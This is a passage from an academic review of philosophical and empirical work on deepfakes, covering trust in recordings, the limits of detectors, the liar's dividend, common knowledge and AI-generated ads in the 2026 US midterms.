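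Millière's work also bears on a problem with Habgood-Coote's definition, which requires a deepfake to be the product of both a recording technology and a deep learning system. Many current programs generate a clip from a typed description, without a camera. On Millière's account, even these clips are never made wholly from scratch, because the program learned from existing recordings. If "product" covers that indirect link, the clips are deepfakes. But if it means that a camera must have contributed to the particular video, the definition leaves out some of the most important fakes now in circulation.

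The looser reading is better, and Habgood-Coote can accept it without giving up much. On his theory of diffuse reliance, someone who passes off a generated clip as footage of a real event still breaks the norms of distribution, even though no filming took place that could have been done badly.

### Technochauvinism

Habgood-Coote's third argument concerns solutions. He borrows the word "technochauvinism" from Meredith Broussard's book *Artificial Unintelligence*, and uses it for a combination of three habits:

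- **Techno-solutionism** recasts social problems as technical ones. Writers on deepfakes discuss how to detect them and neglect the reasons why so many people distrust the media and politicians, often with justification.
- **Techno-optimism** overrates what technology can do. Writers take a few professional deepfakes as typical, when most were crude.
- **Techno-fixation** overlooks the people who design, run and maintain a technology. Writers describe making a deepfake as pressing a button, when it took considerable human skill.

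The view Habgood-Coote criticizes is sometimes called "technological determinism", which usually means the view that technology alone determines how society changes. He still grants that what a technology makes easy affects what people do with it, and calls the resulting practices "techno-social". Deepfake software makes it possible to put a woman's face into a pornographic film, but the social setting explains why people want to and why they so often choose women.

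Habgood-Coote is less fair about who expects better tools to solve the problem. He cites Rini, among others, with a reference to page 7 of her paper, but on that page she raises the idea in order to reject it. She argues that fakers can adapt to each new detector, and may even use it to train their own programs. She adds that corrections rarely travel as far as the original fake, so even a reliable detector would not be enough. She calls this second problem "more fundamental" and a matter of social epistemology, which is close to Habgood-Coote's own position.

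### How hard is it to make a convincing fake?

The evidence for the other two habits quickly became outdated. Habgood-Coote's main examples came from 2022. In one deepfake, Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky's head sat off-centre on a neck of a different colour. In another, Vladimir Putin's teeth popped in and out of view. A fake Elon Musk advertised a cryptocurrency scam in a voice that sounded like a text reader. Making a better deepfake required a large set of images of the target, a powerful computer and familiarity with the software's quirks, and the most effective examples also used skilled impersonators.

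By 2025, much of this was out of date. Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, both released that year, could generate short, realistic clips with matching speech from a typed description. Sora 2 could also place a person in a clip using one brief recording of them. It had become fairly accurate to say that someone could make a deepfake by pressing a button. Viewers can no longer count on a crooked neck to give a fake away, and the experiment with faked lung scans suggests that warning them may not help much.

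Habgood-Coote accepted that perfect imitations of public figures might soon become possible. But he cited the poor quality of existing deepfakes as a sign that such imitations were hard to make. On this point, the people he accused of techno-optimism judged the technology better than he did. His case for social solutions doesn't depend on this mistake, because if anyone can make convincing fakes, it matters even more who makes and spreads them and what happens to those people.

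### What detectors can and can't do

Harris (2024), in *AI or Your Lying Eyes*, explicitly builds on Habgood-Coote's case against relying on automated detectors. Detectors are trained on known fakes and may miss those made by newer methods. They may also correctly report that a video is not a deepfake even though someone has used simpler means, such as careful cutting, to mislead viewers. Either way, the video gains credibility it doesn't deserve. Research on misinformation labels has found this effect. People rated unlabelled falsehoods as more accurate when other falsehoods carried warnings.

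False alarms may be worse, because genuine videos vastly outnumber deepfakes. Suppose a platform has a million videos, 1,000 of them deepfakes, and its detector catches 99% of the deepfakes but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine videos. It will flag 990 deepfakes and 9,990 genuine videos, so a flagged video has only a 9% chance of being fake. Viewers who believe the flags would reject about ten genuine videos for every deepfake.

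Even a perfect deepfake detector would help only people who trusted it. Harris points out that Americans' trust in the technology industry has fallen rapidly since 2017, and that partisans are likely to reject results they dislike. They will find a result especially hard to accept when the video looks entirely real and nobody can explain why the program classified it as fake.

Harris also thinks that detectors threaten people's intellectual autonomy. We can rely on others and still think for ourselves if we choose whom to rely on based on our own values and beliefs, but few users know enough about a detector to choose it that way. This worry is less serious if Habgood-Coote is right that viewers have always relied on camera makers and editors they never chose. Detector developers would be one more such group, although their product's results sometimes conflict with what viewers think they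 see.

These objections count against treating detectors as a complete solution, but a newsroom could still recheck a video that a detector flags. Habgood-Coote notes that studies comparing people with detectors used untrained people, and trained staff might do better. Jacobsen (2024), in *Deepfakes and the promise of algorithmic detectability*, mentions an online course that Reuters and Meta created to teach journalists to spot deepfakes.

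### The parallel with "post-truth"

Habgood-Coote thinks the panic about deepfakes inherited its faults from talk of a "post-truth" era, which spread in 2016 after the Brexit vote and Trump's election. He had argued in earlier work that the phrase has no clear meaning, that the era of truth it implies never existed, and that it encourages people to defend established institutions when they should be reforming them. He finds words like "infopocalypse" just as vague, and thinks they lead people to ask whether everything is broken or basically fine. He also thinks there was never a golden age of trustworthy recordings. As an example of the tendency to defend existing institutions, he cites Nina Schick's book *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse*, which recommends public awareness, support for credible journalism and fact-checkers, better detection tools, and institutions to counter political misinformation.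 He doesn't object to these measures in themselves, but thinks they fail to address the underlying problems of journalism.

The comparison fits popular writing about deepfakes better than it fits the philosophy. Fallis, for example, states the threat as an inequality between two probabilities, which is not vague. The charge of conservatism also fits poorly with Habgood-Coote's own account of the history, in which professionals working for newspapers brought faking under control. Supporting credible journalism may be one of the better ways to maintain their norm.

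### Changing the practice

Habgood-Coote's main proposal is to establish a norm against deepfakes, as press photographers did against faked pictures. He wants people to associate "deepfake" with "faker" rather than "deep learning", and to use the word to criticise those who spread such videos. As an online precedent, he cites the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, which Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started in 2014 to expose Twitter users who were pretending to be Black. However, press photographers could lose work and reputation for faking, while people who post anonymously have very little to lose. Whether such a norm has taken hold since 2023 is an empirical question.

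Habgood-Coote also wants to cut off the money behind deepfake pornography, ban the forums where people exchange it, and take down the free software. He thinks this might cost less and achieve more than detection. Early results are discouraging. Reddit banned its deepfake forum in early 2018, yet Rini reports that the number of deepfakes online nearly doubled during part of 2019. Taking down tools has also become harder to defend as a way of destroying know-how, since the software now supplies most of the skill. The case for cutting off payments and hosting has held up better because it doesn't depend on makers needing skill.

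The case for these measures is strongest for deepfakes that do harm without fooling anyone. Habgood-Coote argues that pornographic deepfakes do their damage as sexist propaganda, by treating women as interchangeable bodies, and fears that racists will use the technology in a similar way against minorities. A Reddit request from January 2018, quoted by Rini, shows that makers know viewers don't have to be fooled. The user asked for a gay sex video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov and explained, "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done."

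The journalist Rana Ayyub was the target of a deepfake sex video in India that same year. According to an article on the legal and security site Lawfare, she could hardly eat or speak for weeks, was terrified to leave her house because of strangers' threats, and stopped writing for months. Even if a detector had confirmed that the video was fake, it could not have stopped the people threatening her.

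## Have people stopped trusting recordings, and have norms against fakes taken hold?

Rini expected people to grow suspicious of all recordings, while Habgood-Coote thought social norms could keep fakes in check. In January 2023, two months before his paper came out, Habgood-Coote wrote on a Cardiff University blog that the collapse which seemed imminent in 2018 had not come. Worries about fake politicians had been "a damp squib", and the best-known deepfake at the time was an act that came fourth on America's Got Talent. He thought people's reliance on social practices helped explain why there had been no collapse. But most deepfakes were still crude in 2023, which explains it just as well, and Rini had been writing about the next five or ten years.

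Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, likewise found no evidence that deepfakes had seriously disrupted an election, even after the technology had improved. In 2023, for example, Ron DeSantis's campaign circulated fake pictures of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the pandemic adviser whom many Republicans disliked, but Trump still beat DeSantis to the nomination. The poor quality of deepfakes can't fully explain this, because fraudsters had used a cloned voice to take $243,000 from an energy company as early as 2019. Cavedon-Taylor's explanation is that voters already encounter so much lying and spin that deepfakes can't make politics much worse. He fears they would do more damage in a more truthful political system.

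Elections are a rough test of Rini's prediction, since people could lose faith in recordings without changing their votes. Surveys of trust are not much better, because trust can fall for reasons other than fakes. Nate Persily of Stanford, quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), thinks that Americans are losing faith in elite institutions anyway and that AI adds to the trend. Experiments can isolate the effect of fakes.

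### Does seeing fakes make people doubt genuine videos?

In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed one group clearly labelled AI-generated videos and another group genuine ones. Both groups, 100 people in all, then watched genuine videos. Those who had started with AI videos doubted the genuine ones more and felt less confident in their judgments, even though the labels meant that nobody had deceived them.

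Deception has a similar effect once people find out about it. In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou gave 951 Germans real or fake news as sound, ordinary video or 360-degree video. Participants who were given fake news rated media as less credible after learning it was fake, whatever the format, while ratings did not fall among those given real news. The experiment also affected people's confidence that they could tell real from fake, even if they had received only real news.

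These results support Rini's claim that fakes can damage trust in genuine recordings, but they don't show that people now distrust all recordings. Someone who has just discovered a fake has good reason to be more careful for a while. The ratings measure how much people believe, so a lower score fits the loss of degree Habgood-Coote describes as well as the change of kind Rini describes.

### Does it pay to call a genuine video fake?

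A politician can gain the liar's dividend by making people doubt the one recording that matters, even if they still trust others. The tactic predates most people's awareness of deepfakes. Early in 2017, the American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of his insulting remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) modelled the experiments in *The Liar's Dividend* on denials like this one.

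They ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some watched it on video instead. Some participants then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another blamed political enemies.

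After written reports, blaming enemies and appealing to uncertainty each raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). In one experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to about 33%. After videos, neither reply helped in February 2021. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022, blaming enemies raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but appealing to uncertainty still didn't help. The replies generally did not reduce trust in the media, and in another experiment fact-checking cancelled the gain in support.

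So video was still better than text at holding politicians to account, as Rini's backstop argument would predict. The one success in 2022 may be an early sign of change, since only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes by then, down from 22% in 2021. But the researchers also ran the later experiment just after an election, when people may have been more willing to defend their own side.

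Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, report a much larger effect for video. They showed 182 Germans a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians, Dade Phelan or Robin Comey, slurring their words. Participants were asked to imagine seeing the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk, and then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. They rated the politicians' leadership ability at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale after the lie and 3.0 after the apology. Those who read the lie were also about one point out of seven more inclined to think the clip had been manipulated.

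Comparing the lie with an apology makes the lie look very effective, because someone who apologises for being drunk at work has admitted it. Belief that the clip was fake explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership scores. The two sets of experiments may therefore be compatible, because a politician caught on video may fare better by lying than by apologising, but not much better than by saying nothing. The German participants also had no political loyalties at stake, and most were students.

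More worryingly, people who read Phelan's apology still weren't sure his video was genuine, even though he had apparently accepted that it was. They rated it 4.1 for manipulation, where 4 meant "undecided". The researchers had just given them a definition of deepfakes, which may have made them more suspicious, but the study took place in early 2024, before the most realistic video generators came out.

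As in the American experiments, the lie did not reduce general trust in the media. Participants who thought the clip was manipulated trusted the media slightly less, but their distrust may have come first.

### A failed denial in Sudan

Real denials are more complicated, since people usually know something about the politician. In 2023, someone leaked a recording of the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and two others giving controversial opinions about the 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders. Ardol replied in July that his opponents had made it with AI. He added that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's. He was alluding to false reports then circulating that the paramilitary leader Hemedti had died. Investigators found the recording was authentic.

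Mohamed (2026) analysed 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*. About 91% expressed distrust of the statement, and 2% accepted it. The most common reason commenters gave for their distrust was that AI could not have made such a recording. One pointed to a satnav in the background and two people talking over each other. Others cited Ardol's reputation.

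In a fake recording from March 2024, Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Of 106 comments on a post that presented the recording as real, 82% expressed distrust and 9% accepted it. But only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed counted for the distrust had to do with AI, while over a third concerned the reputation or motives of the man who posted it. Some commenters believed the recording but defended the order.

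Mohamed concludes that people judged both recordings largely by their political views and their opinion of the source. Popular comments may not represent the public, and both recordings are audio only. Ardol's failure is also only somewhat reassuring. His critics could reject his excuse partly because AI in 2023 seemed unable to produce overlapping voices and background noise, and a politician with more loyal supporters might have persuaded more people.

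### Knowing what other people believe

Even people who believe a video may not act on it if they think others will dismiss it. Hyska's *Deepfakes, Public Announcements, and Political Mobilization* illustrates this with a town called Corruptionville, where everyone trusts the mayor and nobody trusts anyone else. One night the mayor steals public money. Every resident sees it from a window but thinks nobody else did. The next day, a resident called Betty plays a video of the theft at a town meeting.

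The residents all know already that the mayor is a thief. They now learn that everyone else knows, and that everyone knows that everyone knows, which philosophers call common knowledge. If the mayor had been circulating deepfakes for months and the residents had become wary of video, each resident would still know that Betty's video is genuine, but couldn't tell whether the others believed it.

Hyska uses simple payoffs to show why this matters. A resident who wants to hold the mayor to account gains 1 by acting if the others know about the theft, loses 1 by acting if they don't, and gets 0 by staying at home. If she thinks the probability that they know is p, she can expect this from acting:

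p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

She should act only if p is more than 50%, so a small loss of confidence in other people's beliefs, from 55% to 45%, is enough to keep her at home.

The main real example is the murder of George Floyd by Minneapolis police in 2020, after which between 15 and 26 million Americans joined protests. Many Black Americans already knew about police violence without seeing a video. Hyska suggests that such videos mobilise them by showing that everyone else has seen the violence too, though the effect of the Floyd video can't be separated from that of other reporting.

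This creates a problem that Habgood-Coote's theory of individual knowledge doesn't address. Perhaps a viewer can still learn from a video because she trusts the people who made and distributed it, but for the video to produce common knowledge, viewers must also know that they all trust those people. In a divided country, each side might believe the videos on its own channels and not know what the other side believes. Hyska accepts that people can still reach common knowledge if enough of them speak up, but then more of them have to take the risk.

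The experiments on trust don't test this, because they measure participants' own beliefs. One poll is weak evidence that the worry is realistic. In March 2026, 85% of Americans told Marist University that they expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterm elections, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

Hyska also thinks Habgood-Coote gives norms too much credit for limiting fakes in the past. Even silent films usually ran at 16 frames a second, so a forger had to doctor 16 photographs consistently for one second of film. Norms against faking worked alongside this technical barrier and depended on it. If Hyska is right, norms should weaken now that the barrier has gone.

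### Fake campaign videos in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested whether norms against fakes had taken hold. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported at least 164 by early September, and Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reported 220 by mid-October. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that spending on such advertisements was more than 3,000 times higher than in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements.

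Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos did not disclose that AI had helped make them. The true share may be higher, because the project found some of them by searching for AI disclaimers, which makes labelled videos easier to find.

The norm Habgood-Coote had in mind is against passing off an inaccurate deepfake as a real video, so a missing label does not always breach it. Using AI to enhance an ordinary scene, for example, need not mislead anyone about what happened. The videos of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, come closer to breaching it because they show an event that never happened. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, found that he had written the social media posts he seemed to read aloud, but that the clips of him reading them were fake.

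Some evidence suggests that a norm against fakes existed. PolitiFact cites November 2025 research that found campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared a backlash from the media and the public, but it adds that this attitude seems to be changing. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) reports that Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos, betting that voters would disapprove. Journalists followed stricter rules. When The Texas Tribune (2026) printed a still from a fake video of Senator John Cornyn dancing with Representative Jasmine Crockett, it added its own AI label and marked the picture in red.

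This resembles the 1920s, when many press photographers condemned faking but the Evening Graphic kept doing it. However, the Graphic was one disreputable tabloid, while groups allied with a governing party paid for most of the fakes in 2026. People had plenty of opportunity to use "deepfake" as an insult, as Habgood-Coote recommended, but the biggest spenders were not deterred. Voters might still deter them, since FiftyPlusOne points to growing evidence that AI advertisements can backfire.

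### Labels, bans and records of origin

The law partly explains the missing labels. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state rules. FiftyPlusOne cites a count of at least 29 states that prohibit or restrict AI in campaign advertisements. A federal bill, the REAL Political Advertisements Act, would require advertisers to disclose their use of AI. Senator Amy Klobuchar and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced it in 2023, but neither chamber had voted on it as of March 2026, according to Political Bytes (2026).

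Texas bans political deepfakes instead of requiring labels, but the ban, which makes publishing one a misdemeanour, covers only the 30 days before an election. The group behind some of the Talarico videos published them months earlier, and by late June they had appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher, told PolitiFact that much of the damage would be done before the ban began.

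Disclosure laws and bans are social remedies of the kind Habgood-Coote favours, because they penalise people for breaking a norm. But a label may not be enough, even if everyone reads and believes it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone admitting guilt. Warning them that this particular video was fake weakened its influence, but the video still affected people who said they believed the warning.

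A general warning that deepfakes exist made people less convinced of the person's guilt, even though it didn't make them more likely to call the video fake. If general warnings make people discount genuine confessions in the same way, public awareness campaigns could help bring about the indiscriminate distrust Rini fears.

Another approach is to establish where genuine videos came from. Hyska describes proposals for a blockchain record, much like the one Laas wants, that would let people trace pictures from one platform to another. This could help a bystander who films a police shooting without the backing of a news organization. The remedy is partly social, since it works only if platforms preserve the record. It would also avoid the risk of detectors mislabeling real images as fake. Hyska notes that in October 2023, detection software wrongly classified images of apparent atrocities in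 the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as AI-generated, which gave people a reason to dismiss them.

### Will fakes defeat themselves?

Fakes might limit their own numbers even if norms and labels fail. Atencia-Linares and Artiga argue this in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, extending Fallis's comparison with snakes. If harmless snakes that mimic the stripes of venomous ones became too common, predators would learn to ignore the stripes, and the mimics would lose their protection. Likewise, if deepfakes were everywhere, people would ignore them and nobody could use them to spread false beliefs.

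The argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because when predators start ignoring warning colours, venomous snakes lose their protection along with their harmless mimics. Similarly, viewers who ignore all videos can't be fooled by deepfakes, but they also lose recordings as a backstop for testimony, as Rini fears.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga expect other mechanisms, including the cost of faking, to stop things going that far. Whether they are right depends heavily on how high that cost is. If a fake would be worth $10,000 to its maker when every viewer believed it, and proportionately less when fewer did, then at a cost of $1,000 it would stop being profitable once fewer than 10% of viewers believed it. At a cost of $10, it would remain profitable until fewer than 0.1% did. Cheap generators therefore allow fakes to multiply until very little trust is left.

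Cavedon-Taylor replies with the example of trolling. Someone in the early days of the internet might have predicted that trolls would lose their power once there were too many of them, or once people stopped assuming that strangers online were sincere. Trolls became common anyway, and some moved on to worse things, such as publishing people's private details or making false reports to send armed police to their homes.

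The comparison works best for fakes that don't need to be believed. A troll can upset people who know what he is doing, and so can the maker of a pornographic deepfake. A forged confession loses most of its value if nobody believes it, so Atencia-Linares and Artiga may be right about fakes of that kind. But political fakes can also do harm without being believed. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who recognised them as fake. Most of the damage was temporary, but that may be enough for a campaign that releases its video a few days before the vote.
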